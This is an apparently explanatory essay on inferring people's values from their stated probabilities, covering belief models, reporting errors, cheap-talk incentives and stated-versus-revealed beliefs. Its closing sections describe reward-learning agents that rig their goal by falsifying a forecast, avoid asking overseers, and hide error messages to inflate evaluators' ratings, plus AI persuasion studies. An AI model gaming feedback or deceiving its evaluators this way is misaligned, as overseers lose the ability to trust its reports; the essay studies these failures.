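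In this theory, a rater thinks in terms of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". Her human belief model includes these features, how far each one is really present in a given piece of behaviour, and how far she believes it is present when she sees the evidence. Her score is the sum, over all features, of what each feature is worth to her times how far she believes it is present. If the AI knows the whole belief model, each score gives it an equation about her values.

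Suppose the AI leaves Eva uninsured for a year, saving her 300, and she rates this as good as having been insured. She believes the chance of a flood was 3%, though it was actually 1%. Let v be how bad each percentage point of risk is for her, in money. Using her belief, 3v = 300, so v is 100, which makes her neutral toward risk. Using the actual chance, v is 300.

Now suppose that being uninsured also spared her some paperwork, and let h be what that is worth to her. Her rating then tells the AI only that

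300 + h = 3v.

She may be indifferent to paperwork and neutral about risk (h = 0, v = 100), or she may hate both (h = 300, v = 200). Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for the range of values that the ratings leave open. Another rating can remove it. If she would also be indifferent between buying and going without a 600 policy that had the same paperwork and covered a risk she believes is 4.5%, then 600 + h = 4.5v, and the only solution to both equations is h = 300 and v = 200.

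A belief model is complete when the ambiguity about the rater's values disappears. This happens, in particular, if her beliefs about the things she rates vary enough that adding and scaling them can produce every combination of features that can occur. When two features always occur together in the ratings, the AI needs to learn what each is worth separately only if they can occur apart in reality.

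Nobody has a full list of the features a person thinks in, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One belief model covers another if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the other allows. Suppose the AI keeps separate figures for river floods and burst pipes, while Eva thinks only about the total risk of water damage. Her feature is the sum of the AI's two. If the AI's figures for her beliefs also add up to her belief about the total, its model covers hers. If its model is also complete, the AI can use it in place of hers and still infer her values correctly. If she cares only whether the risk is above some level, the AI's model would need another feature, because adding the figures can't reproduce that.

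A larger belief model is more likely to cover the person's own belief model, but needs more varied ratings to be complete. Lang and Forré tentatively propose building one from the internal features of a large AI model. It would still have to represent what the rater believed each time. For yes-or-no features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, one could ask raters directly how likely they think it is. Lang and Forré instead assume the belief model. Of all these methods, only the economists' surveys use probabilities that people state.

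| Work | Source of the person's beliefs |
|---|---|
| Delavande; Miller and colleagues | Women state probabilities in a survey |
| Evans and colleagues | The program infers beliefs from actions, together with values |
| Laidlaw and Russell | The learner assumes that the person judges probabilities correctly from the evidence she uses |
| Dandekar and colleagues | Videos influence beliefs, and written comments provide a check |
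| Lang and Forré | The AI starts with the belief model, or one that covers it |

### What a slightly wrong model does to inferred values

No error model for Eva's reports will be exactly right, and neither will any model of how she makes decisions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied whether small mistakes in a model of human decisions could cause large errors in what an AI infers. They measured a mistake by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how the person behaves and how the model predicts she will behave.

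Their first result is that for any task with a continuous range of actions, any set of observations and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the AI's model but whose values the AI gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. To construct such a person, they change her behaviour only around the actions the AI observed. For example, she might be vastly more likely to choose actions in a tiny interval around the observed one, but only if she has one particular kind of values. The interval is so narrow that her behaviour as a whole hardly changes, yet an observation inside it is overwhelming evidence about what she wants, which an AI unaware of the change will miss completely.

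Real people are unlikely to be like this, and Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. Suppose, roughly, that as something becomes more valuable to a person, an option that has become less attractive to her never becomes more attractive again. Then the average squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the divergence. This condition doesn't always hold, and they give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

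The constant can be large. For a person with false beliefs about what her actions lead to, their limit on the divergence is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ/(1 − γ)²,

where Δ measures the error in her beliefs. Believing in a 3% chance when the model says 1% gives a Δ of only 0.04, because the probabilities of a flood and of no flood are each off by 0.02. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a γ of 0.9, the limit is 32, which is too high to rule out much. A lower limit also doesn't guarantee that each improvement to the model makes the inferred values more accurate.

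The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, people who cared too much about immediate rewards, and people who were still learning a task. In each case, small errors in the AI's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred values. The researchers then had ten people play a spacecraft-landing game, in which the players tended to misjudge gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the AI's model step by step from nearly perfect play towards the imitation, the error in the inferred values fell. This is good evidence that inference isn't usually fragile, but the model was moving straight towards the right answer. A researcher who corrects one bias while overlooking another might not see the same steady improvement.

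Eva's case is sensitive for a simpler reason. Because r is 0.03/π, a threefold error in her credence makes r wrong by a factor of three, even though the error is only two percentage points. An AI could reduce this problem by also learning from her choices about events with middling probabilities. If her reports are typically off by 0.7 in log-odds, a stated 3% leaves r uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, while a stated 50% leaves it between about 0.75 and 1.5 times the AI's estimate. But Eva may feel differently about likely losses than about rare ones, and most insurance is against rare ones.

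## Weighing self-reports against other evidence

An AI usually has other evidence of what Ann believes besides the probability she states. It may also know what she did, which forecast she read and, in a laboratory, how her brain responded. For each source, it needs a likelihood, which is how probable that evidence would be under each credence she might have. If the errors in the sources are independent, the AI multiplies its prior by the likelihoods and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1.

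When the errors are normal in log-odds and the prior is flat, this amounts to a weighted average in which each source's weight is one over its error variance. Suppose Ann says "0.8", with an error that has a standard deviation of 0.5, and her behaviour suggests 0.6, with a standard deviation of 1. In log-odds these are 1.39 and 0.41. The weights are 1/0.5² = 4 and 1/1² = 1, so the estimate is

(4 × 1.39 + 1 × 0.41)/5 = 1.19,

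which is a credence of 0.77. Its standard deviation is 1/√5 = 0.45, a little better than the 0.5 for her report alone.

### When two sources share a mistake

Suppose a friend has just told Ann about getting soaked, and for one morning she is more worried about rain than usual. The story raises the number she states and also makes her more likely to take her umbrella. If the AI wants to know her usual credence, both sources are wrong in the same direction. Write σ₁ for the standard deviation of the error in her report, σ₂ for that of her behaviour, and ρ for the correlation between the two errors. The best weight on her behaviour is then

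(σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

With the same figures and a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0, so the AI should ignore her behaviour and go back to 0.8.

To see why, suppose we knew the error in her report. Our best guess for the error in her behaviour would be ρσ₂/σ₁ times as large, and here that factor is exactly 1. Her behaviour therefore contains the error in her report plus some further noise, so it adds no information about her belief once we have the report. An AI that wrongly assumed the errors were independent would still answer 0.77 and claim a standard deviation of 0.45. The actual standard deviation would be 0.53, which is larger than that of the report alone.

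If the correlation is higher still, the weight becomes negative. At 0.8 it is −1/3, and the estimate rises to 0.85, above both sources. Any shared mistake now affects her behaviour more than her report, so the lower credence implied by her behaviour suggests that both are too low. An AI would have to know the correlation very well to rely on this.

### Using one choice twice

The AI can't observe Ann's credence directly, so it had to infer the 0.6 from her behavior. Suppose she stood at the door, unable to decide whether to take the umbrella. She is indifferent when π + u = 1, where u is the utility of being dry but encumbered. The AI guessed from what it knows about other people that u is 0.4, which gives a credence of 0.6. The standard deviation of 1 reflects the AI's uncertainty about u.

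After combining this with her report, the AI puts her credence at 0.77, so u is 0.23. This step is fine, but the AI might then treat 0.23 as new evidence about her values and average it with its original guess of 0.4. That would give a u of 0.26 with a smaller margin of error, even though the guess had already helped to produce the 0.77. Each further round would move u closer to 0.4 and make the AI more confident, even though Ann had only hesitated once.

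To avoid this, the AI can infer her credence and her values together:

p(π, u | q, choice) ∝ p(π) p(u) p(q | π) p(choice | π, u).

Each piece of evidence appears once. With the figures above, the most likely combination is again a credence of 0.77 and a u of 0.23, but the AI now also tracks how they are connected. If her credence is really 0.85, u has to be 0.15.

Joint inference doesn't settle how much of a choice is due to belief and how much to values. If the AI had no idea what u was, it could learn nothing about Ann's credence from her hesitation. Its best estimate of her credence would be the 0.8 she stated, and its estimate of u would be 0.2. Behaviour helps us estimate a person's beliefs only to the extent that we already know something about their values. The AI would also miss a steady bias in Ann's reports. If she always says "0.8" when she believes 0.7, the AI will conclude that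 u is 0.2 when it is 0.3.

Other knowledge about what Ann wants can break the tie. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can. If the AI knows he hates anchovies, it can conclude that he probably made a mistake. De Font-Reaulx also argues that an AI can infer some values from others, since anyone who cares about their health will want no scorpions in the bedroom, even if they have never seen one. Similarly, learning that Ann has a bad shoulder would suggest a low u before she packed anything, provided she thinks carrying an umbrella would hurt.

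Another way is to add a choice for which we know roughly what she wants, such as a small bet on rain. Yamin and colleagues point out that a rational agent should act on the same credence in every task that depends on the same event, whatever is at stake. The AI could therefore infer her credence from the bet and use it to interpret her choice about the umbrella. This works only if she uses the same credence for both choices, and experiments with games give some reason to doubt that people do.

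### Playing against one's own stated beliefs

When researchers set the payoffs in an experiment, they have a better idea of what players want. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), people played 14 two-player games. Each player chose one of three actions, and each player's payoff depended on both choices. Participants also stated how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each action. On average, in almost half of the games, they did not choose the best response, which is the action with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities. Someone choosing at random would have missed it in two-thirds of the games.

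The stated beliefs may not have been the ones behind the choices. Participants' statements showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions did. An earlier version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* suggests that people paid more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing. Being asked what an opponent will do may prompt someone to look at the opponent's payoffs. The answer would then be sincere, but a poor guide to an action the person chose without considering those payoffs.

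Participants may instead have held the same beliefs throughout and failed to work out how to act on them. Careless slips can't fully explain the mismatch, because the two sets of answers were still statistically inconsistent under a model that allowed for noisy decisions.

The researchers may also have been wrong about what participants wanted. Suppose a player thinks her opponent is equally likely to choose any of three actions. An action that pays 90 against one of them and nothing against the others is worth 30 on average. A cautious player may still prefer a sure 25, and the researchers would count her as inconsistent even though she was only avoiding risk.

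Later experiments make this last explanation less likely. Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found that 67.2% of actions in ten similar games were best responses. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list rates from seven studies, ranging from 52% to 89%. The highest rate comes from games with only two actions, where random choice would achieve 50%. Their table gives Rey-Biel's rate as 69% in games where the players' total payoff is fixed, and 65% in the rest. Wanting to increase the total payoff can't explain the failures in the fixed-total games.

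In Wolff and Folli's own experiment, unusual values are even less likely to explain why choices differed from reported beliefs. In each of 24 rounds, 55 participants picked one of four labelled boxes and could win €7 if a randomly selected person from an earlier experiment had picked a different one. Dislike of risk makes no difference when there is only one prize, and participants' choices couldn't affect someone who had already finished. They should therefore have picked the box they thought the other person was least likely to have chosen. When their reports singled out one box as least likely, they picked it only 68.4% of the time.

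Wolff and Folli's explanation is that people don't have one probability in mind. They describe someone who bets on her football team during a lively conversation, thinking it has a 60% chance of winning. On the way home she remembers that a top scorer is injured and thinks the chance is 33%. Over the next few days her estimate keeps changing, though she learns nothing new. In their model, a person has a spread of possible probabilities and draws one at random each time she consults her belief, so her action and her report come from separate draws.

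Suppose there are two options, and a fraction ε of her draws favour a different option from the one her average belief favours. Her action will match her report if both draws favour the same option, which has a probability of

ε² + (1 − ε)².

If ε is 0.2, this is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, so someone who goes against her own average belief one time in five will seem inconsistent about one time in three.

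In a second experiment, Wolff and Folli asked for the same probabilities again after a seven-second pause, and people often gave different ones. The main experiment also varied how many choices from the earlier experiment participants saw, up to 360. Overall, more information made no difference to consistency. But when the information agreed with a participant's report about which box was least popular, consistency rose from about 74% with little information to 81% with all 360 choices, according to a line fitted to the data. When they disagreed, it fell from about 62% to 47%. The model predicts this because information that contradicts what someone expected can leave them less sure.

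There are two reasons for caution. Wolff and Folli acknowledge that they developed the model after seeing that information had no overall effect, although they used it to make predictions for the later experiments. They also sorted the rounds using the stated beliefs, which are one side of the comparison they were trying to explain.

If the model is right, an AI should ask Ann more than once, to learn her average credence and how much it varies. It still can't know which probability she drew when she picked up the umbrella. If her report and her behaviour come from separate draws, their errors are independent, so the AI can use the simple weighted average to estimate her usual credence. If she states a number and acts on it immediately, one draw may produce both. Her report would then be excellent evidence about that choice, but the choice would add no information about her usual credence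 beyond the report. Asking people for a probability before they act can also change what they do. Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, found this in a repeated game, though only in early rounds and for players with strongly asymmetric payoffs.

### Investors who barely act on their expectations

A prize of €7 gives people little reason to think hard. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) studied people with much more at stake. Every two months, the asset manager Vanguard asked a sample of its American clients what return they expected from the stock market over the next year, and how likely they thought various ranges of returns were. The average respondent had about $520,000 at Vanguard, and the researchers compared the answers with the clients' actual investments. The figures here are from the 2020 working paper,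 which covers 46,419 responses.

Clients who expected higher returns did hold more shares, but not many more. Each extra percentage point of expected return went with only 0.69 percentage points more of the portfolio in shares. Giglio and colleagues compare this with a standard model by Robert Merton, in which an investor's share of money in stocks should be

(expected return − safe return)/(γ × variance of returns),

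where γ measures how much she dislikes risk. Stock returns have historically had a standard deviation of about 20%, so their variance is 0.04. With a typical γ of 4, an extra point of expected return should add 1/(4 × 0.04) = 6.25 points, about nine times what they found.

An AI that took the reports and the model at face value would conclude that these people have a risk aversion (γ) of 36, when experiments usually find between 3 and 10. But with a γ of 36 and a typical expected advantage of 6 percentage points for stocks over safe investments, they would keep only about 4% of their money in stocks, and they kept 67.5%. Extreme risk aversion would explain why their portfolios respond so little to their expectations, but it can't explain why they own so much stock.

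Random errors in the reports explain part of the gap, since they make any relationship look weaker. Giglio and colleagues measured each client's expectation in two ways, using the return the client stated and the average implied by the client's probabilities for the ranges. Using each measure to correct for random errors in the other raised the estimated effect from 0.69 to 1.18. The true effect could be larger if the same mistakes affected both answers, but Giglio and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much of the remaining gap.

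They find better evidence that people hold the beliefs but don't act on them. After the correction, the effect was 1.76 for clients who traded more than 4% of their portfolio a month and 0.74 for those who traded less than 0.5%. It was also larger for people who logged in often, and in accounts where selling shares didn't trigger a tax bill. It was 3.55 for confident, attentive clients who traded often in such accounts, though anything from about 1 to 6 would fit the data. Clients chose how often to trade, so those who traded a lot may differ in other ways too.

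The effect was 1.45 for clients who were extremely confident in their answers and 0.81 for those with little confidence. This may be because people reasonably hesitate to act on beliefs they are unsure of, because their reports of those beliefs are less accurate, or both.

The most useful finding for a value learner is that changes in clients' beliefs hardly predicted when they would trade, but helped predict whether they bought or sold, and how much, when they did. An AI that treated an untouched portfolio as a new choice each month would infer that the client hardly cares about returns. It would do better to learn from the trades. In an earlier study of Vanguard clients whose employers had enrolled them automatically, 89% still had all their money in the default investment a year later, which probably reflects inertia more than beliefs or values.

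### Beliefs inferred from answers, information and brains

Psychologists sometimes infer a person's beliefs from how she responds to carefully controlled evidence. *Nonparametric inference of prior probabilities from Bayes-optimal behavior* (Paninski, 2005) gives a general method for doing this. Suppose someone watches a coin being tossed and keeps estimating the probability of tails. After three tails in four tosses, she says 0.6. If she had relied only on the tosses, she would have said 0.75. The difference shows that she expected the coin to be roughly fair, and her answer is the one she would give if she had previously seen three heads and three tails. Each answer further constrains what she could have believed at the start, and a computer can search for beliefs that fit all her answers.

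In simulations with 150 tosses, the method recovered the starting beliefs accurately. But it assumes that the person updates by Bayes' rule, or nearly so, and that the experimenter knows both how she interprets the evidence and how much she minds different errors. Updating by Bayes' rule is a strong assumption, because the people who drew histograms for Howe and colleagues largely ignored their earlier histograms. Different starting beliefs may also fit the same answers. Paninski leaves open how to estimate a person's beliefs and her attitude to errors together, a problem that value learners also face.

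An AI can also consider what Ann has seen or been told. If she read a forecast of 0.2 at breakfast, her credence is probably near 0.2. Unlike inferring her credence from her behaviour, this requires no assumptions about what she wants, but it does assume that she noticed, understood, trusted and remembered the forecast. In the last round of Wolff and Folli's experiment, participants saw all 360 earlier choices, including the one they were playing against, yet about a quarter of their reports disagreed with that information about which box was least likely.

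Brain imaging can also provide evidence about beliefs. Activity in a brain region called the ventral striatum tracks reward prediction errors, the differences between the rewards people get and the rewards they expected. In *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, Bucher, Yan and colleagues propose using these signals to infer both beliefs and preferences. A large response to winning a prize can mean that the person valued it highly or that she didn't expect to win it, so a single signal still doesn't separate beliefs from preferences.

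In principle, comparing wins with losses could separate how much someone values a prize from how likely she thinks she is to win it. Suppose the prize is worth v to her and her credence in winning is π. She expects πv, so her prediction error is v − πv if she wins and −πv if she loses. The difference between these errors is v. If the measured signals are 5 for a win and −5 for a loss, v is 10 and π is 0.5. If they are 5 and −1.25, v is 6.25 and π is 0.2. This works only if her credence is the same on both occasions and the scanner measures good and bad surprises on the same scale.

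When Bucher and colleagues described the project in 2022, the imaging was still under way and they had only behavioural results. In a pilot with 55 people, participants' valuations of lotteries closely followed the chance of winning, and were slightly more pessimistic when that chance was partly hidden. Even if the imaging succeeds, the researchers will have calibrated the signals using lotteries with known prizes, whereas the value of Ann's umbrella to her is unknown.

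Finally, researchers could use an AI model's internal activity as a stand-in for a person's beliefs, as Lang and Forré suggest for modelling raters. Researchers have trained small programs called probes to distinguish true claims from false ones using this activity. However, Yamin and colleagues note that a probe learns from labelled examples, which makes it hard to treat its output as the model's own belief. This problem is worse when the beliefs are supposed to be Ann's. A probe trained on the truth would identify what is true, including things she has never heard of. One trained on her stated probabilities would learn her reporting errors along with her beliefs, so its errors would be strongly correlated with those in her reports and it could add very little evidence.

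We could instead ask the model what someone such as Ann would believe after reading the same evidence. But the models that Yamin and colleagues tested left relevant information out of their stated probabilities, so the answer may not fully reflect the model's own judgement. The model may also think differently from Ann.

### Comparing approval with action

What people do often differs from what they approve of. For example, they tend to make less patient choices than the ones they endorse, and an employer may treat candidates unequally while sincerely disapproving of it. One proposal, from an online discussion of value learning, treats actions and approval as two sources of evidence with different biases. It assumes that whatever they have in common is more likely to reflect the person's beliefs and values, while differences between them are more likely to come from bias.

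Eva was willing to pay at most 300 to insure against a 10,000 flood loss. Suppose that a month later, when an AI offers to renew the policy for her, she approves any price up to 200. She may have been frightened when she bought the policy or complacent when she reviewed it. The two limits differ by 100, but her behaviour alone can't show which one is biased, so the AI still needs an assumption about her biases.

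Asking Eva for her credence each time would help. If she said "3%" when buying and "2%" when reviewing, her expected loss fell from 300 to 200. She was neutral about risk both times, and only her belief changed. If she said "3%" both times, the AI would have to look for another explanation, such as fear. The comparison would still miss any bias that affects both buying and reviewing. If Eva gives small chances too much weight in both cases, the AI will mistake this for something she values.

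### Estimating one person's reporting errors

To weight Ann's reports properly, an AI needs to know how large her reporting errors are. Measuring them requires questions for which we know what Ann believes. Knowing the true answers to general-knowledge questions isn't enough to distinguish a Carl from a Dina.

The best candidates are chances that we tell Ann. Suppose she typically says "70%" when we show her a spinner with an 80% chance of landing on red, and "30%" when the chance is 20%. In log-odds, her answers are 0.85 and −0.85 when they should be 1.39 and −1.39, so she multiplies the true log-odds by about 0.61. If she shrinks her credence in rain in the same way, we can divide the log-odds of her answer by 0.61, which turns a stated 0.8 into 0.91. If her answers about the same spinner also vary from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, the same division raises that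 standard deviation to 0.49. An AI might arrive at an error of about 0.5, like the one in the first example, in this way.

The correction may not carry over to questions that matter more. In Zihlmann's experiments, the pull towards an even split was more than twice as strong for rankings as for urns. The average answer about ranking first was 37.7%. Correcting it with the weight from the urns would lower it only to 33.4%, whereas the weight from the rankings would lower it to 15.5%.

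Spinners also leave out much of what makes beliefs hard to report. Someone who has just heard "80%" only has to repeat it, whereas someone thinking about rain has to turn clouds, memories and a half-heard forecast into a number. In Wolff and Folli's terms, a belief about a fair coin has no spread, while a belief about a football match may have a lot. People also have no reason to mislead us about a spinner. The farmer with hay in the field might report a spinner's probabilities perfectly and still overstate the chance of rain. The employer who is wrong about his own bias would also pass the spinner test.

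We could ask harder questions, for example by describing two urns, drawing some chips from one of them and asking which urn they came from. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability, but we would no longer know what Ann believes, because she might reason incorrectly and report the result faithfully.

An AI can estimate the error in people's reports on the subject it is studying, without using questions whose answers are already known, by asking about the same belief in two ways, as Giglio and colleagues did. Their two measures of expected returns had a correlation of 0.49. If the errors in both were independent and equally large, about half of the variation between clients' answers would be error. However, a mistake that affects both answers in the same way would raise the correlation and lead the AI to underestimate the error.

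## Self-reports that steer the AI collecting them

A spinner test measures how well Ann turns a chance into a number when nothing depends on her answer. If an AI will act on the answer, she may choose the number for its effect. Suppose an AI salts the path outside her house each winter evening. It controls the amount of salt with a dial that runs from 0 to 1, which it sets to the probability of ice she states. Ann thinks ice is 5% likely, but she once broke her wrist on that path and wants the dial at 0.3, so she says "30%".

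An AI that took her reported 30% as her credence would overestimate it sixfold and learn nothing about her fear of falling. Asking her again wouldn't expose the misreport, and neither would asking for the probability of no ice, since she can easily plan to say "70%". Paying her by a scoring rule would help only if the payment mattered more to her than the path.

### How much a shaded report can convey

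The AI could learn how much people exaggerate and subtract it, but people who noticed would then exaggerate more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out which outcomes can be stable. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver chooses an action that affects them both. Economists call the sender's messages cheap talk because their content has no direct effect on the sender's payoff.

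Suppose people's credences in ice, π, are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that everyone wants the dial 0.1 higher than the AI would choose. If the AI sets the dial to a, its loss is (a − π)² and the person's loss is (a − π − 0.1)². Complete honesty can't last, because if the AI believed every report, someone with a credence of 0.5 would say "0.6".

Sobel and Crawford prove that in any equilibrium, where each side does as well as it can given what the other does, the message reveals only which of several intervals the credence lies in. Suppose there are two intervals that meet at c. When the AI hears "low", it sets the dial to the average of the lower interval, c/2. When it hears "high", it chooses (1 + c)/2. Someone whose credence is exactly c must find the two settings equally good, or people just to one side of c would switch messages. She wants c + 0.1, so that must lie halfway between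 them:

c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = 1/4 + c/2.

This gives c = 0.3, with dial settings of 0.15 and 0.65. A person at the boundary wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from each setting.

Three intervals won't fit. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the general rule that neighbouring intervals differ in length by four times the disagreement, or 0.4 here. Even if the lowest interval had almost no length, the other two would need at least 0.4 and 0.8, which together exceed the scale's length of 1. In the most informative equilibrium, the AI therefore learns only whether the credence is below or above 0.3. People may still state precise numbers, but "5%" and "25%" will mean the same thing.

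If the disagreement were only 0.01, the same rule would allow seven intervals. If everyone wanted 0.25 more, as Ann does, the AI would learn nothing from their reports. There is also always an equilibrium in which the AI ignores what people say and they have no reason to say anything meaningful. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of experiments on the model, points out that the theory doesn't explain how people would reach one equilibrium rather than another.

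The result assumes that the AI knows exactly how much extra caution people want, that people know how it will respond, and that they don't mind lying. In experiments, people share more information than the theory predicts. This is only partly reassuring, because *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) found that most truthful messages in its strategic game were also the sender's best move, given what the sender believed about the other players. People who are honest with an AI today may stop being honest once they learn what it does with their answers.

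Giving the AI its own evidence about the weather may not help either. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that a receiver's private information can make the sender's reports less informative. Exaggeration also gets worse when an AI averages many answers. If ten neighbours share the salt and each report counts for a tenth, someone who wants to raise the average by 2 points has to add 20 points to her own report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a related problem in training, where raters misreport their preferences to steer the finished model.

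### Asking about caution directly

If the AI works for Ann alone, it partly causes the conflict by insisting on a dial setting equal to her credence. It has no good reason to insist, because her fear of falling is one of the values it is meant to learn. It could instead ask her separately how likely ice is and how much extra caution she wants. If it adds the answers, she can say "5%" and "25 points" and get the 0.3 she wants without misleading anyone.

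Ann has no reason to lie under this arrangement, but she has little reason to be careful, since "30%" and "no extra" would produce the same setting as 5% and 25 extra points. The settings would differ only after new evidence arrives. Suppose the AI reads a forecast that is ten times as probable if there will be no ice. A credence of 5% should fall to about 0.5%, and with her 25 points the dial would be at about 0.26. If she had said "30%" and "no extra", the AI would lower the dial to 0.04. Explaining this to Ann would give her a reason to report her credence and her extra points separately.

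The arrangement stops working if the AI discounts requests for caution, as it might when the whole street shares the salt. People would then have a reason to exaggerate both answers.

Another remedy is to let Ann set the dial. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that handing a decision to the better-informed party works better than asking for their advice, as long as the disagreement isn't too large relative to the uncertainty. When the disagreement in the example is 0.1, the AI's average loss is 0.031 if it relies on people's messages and only 0.01 if they set the dial themselves. By the AI's own standard, ignoring them would be better than letting them set the dial only if they wanted more than about 0.29 extra.

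But a dial setting, like the choice of an umbrella, doesn't separate Ann's credence from her wish for caution, so the AI salts the path correctly tonight but learns very little that it can use elsewhere. Control also affects what people bother to find out. In the model of *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who makes the decision learns only which action is best for him. Ann might work out how much salt she wants without considering how likely ice is, and the AI would need that probability to warn the postman.

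### Learning that an AI can rig or influence

Suppose Ann always says what she thinks. If her answers determine the AI's goal, the AI can still gain by changing what she thinks. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. It describes a learning process as a rule that gives each possible reward function a probability, based on everything that has happened.

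A process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it should expect to end up with, averaging over the possibilities. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change:

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) P(world | history),

where the sum covers every way the world might be. The agent's actions can help it discover which world it is in, but they can't alter which reward function is right in that world.

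Suppose Ann reads an accurate forecast each evening on a screen that the AI controls, then states her credence in ice. If her credence is above 0.5, the AI's goal that night is to keep the path free of ice. Otherwise, its goal is to save salt. The AI gets 10 points for achieving its goal but loses 4 if it has to spread salt. Half the nights are freezing. If the AI doesn't alter the forecast, it gets 10 points on mild nights and 6 on freezing ones, for an average of 8.

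If the AI can show a mild forecast every night, the process is riggable. Ann will always say that ice is unlikely, the goal will always be to save salt, and the AI will get 10 points for doing nothing.

Suppose instead that the AI can only choose, before seeing the forecast, whether the screen will show it correctly or show the opposite. Each goal will come up on half the nights whichever it chooses, so the process is no longer riggable. But the AI gains by reversing the screen. On freezing nights Ann will say that ice is unlikely, so the AI can save salt. On mild nights she will say that ice is likely, but the path will be clear anyway. The AI again gets 10 points every night for doing nothing, and the path is icy whenever Ann needed salt. Armstrong and colleagues give a similar example of a chess program that can swap its goal from winning to losing, because losing is much easier.

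The process becomes uninfluenceable if the goal depends on what Ann would have said after reading the accurate forecast. Tampering with the screen would then change her words without changing the goal.

An agent may also avoid asking. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple programs on a grid where an agent could ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and banking paid more. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It kept an even mixture of the two goals and chose banking. This scored 4.9 under the mixture but −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it, where it could have scored 0.9. An AI could similarly learn not to ask Ann about ice on freezing nights.

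The same incentive applies to reports about past beliefs. If an AI persuades Eva that she thought a flood was 3% likely when she actually thought it was 1% likely, the AI will infer that she is neutral about risk and will have fewer policies to buy for her.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

An AI can benefit from a false belief without controlling a screen. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse feedback from people who see only some of what an AI does. In their example, an AI installing software can hide error messages. An empty log may then mean that the AI didn't try to install anything, or that the installation failed and the AI hid the error.

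In their model, people rate what they see by averaging the values of what might have happened, weighted by their credences. Suppose that leaving the computer alone is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. An evaluator who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure will rate it 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Ordinary training treats this rating as the value of whatever the AI did, so the AI learns to hide its errors.

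Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the AI's work looks better than it is. They also describe overjustification, in which the AI makes its work worse in order to make a good impression, for example by cluttering the output with needlessly detailed logs. They prove that if what people see is fully determined by what happened, training of this kind produces either the best behaviour or at least one of these faults.

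Asking the evaluator for her credence could help. If she says "10%", and the AI knows that an untouched computer is worth 0, it can divide −0.6 by 0.1 and recover the −6. But the correction is sensitive to misreports. If she says "20%" when she believed 10%, the AI will calculate −3, and hiding an error will again look better than showing it.

Lang and colleagues assume that the AI can't directly affect what people observe, and they leave aside AIs that report the results of their own work. They mention that such an AI might manage someone's money and assure them that the money is growing when it isn't. An AI that talks to its evaluators can change their credences.

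### How far conversation moves people

The best recent evidence on this concerns political attitudes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Some talked to an AI and others to a human persuader, without being told which. The AI shifted their ratings more than any group of human persuaders did, including elite debaters who had prepared for weeks.

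The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments answered. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

People may have changed their answers without changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention or a wish to please researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That is a good reason to think the 1.9 points that lasted were real changes of mind. The other 11 points could be real changes that faded, or politeness towards a partner that had just spent a quarter of an hour making a case. Politeness should have affected conversations with human persuaders too, so it doesn't easily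 explain why the AI did better, unless people felt more obliged to agree with a partner that wrote so much more.

In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. The AI changed what people did with their money, but this doesn't show that it changed their beliefs. Someone may give because she now believes the charity is effective, but she may also give because she cares more about children or feels pressured. Agreement with a policy is ambiguous in the same way. A value learner would learn more from a study that asked people for the probability of a checkable event and then, weeks later, had someone else offer them a bet on it.

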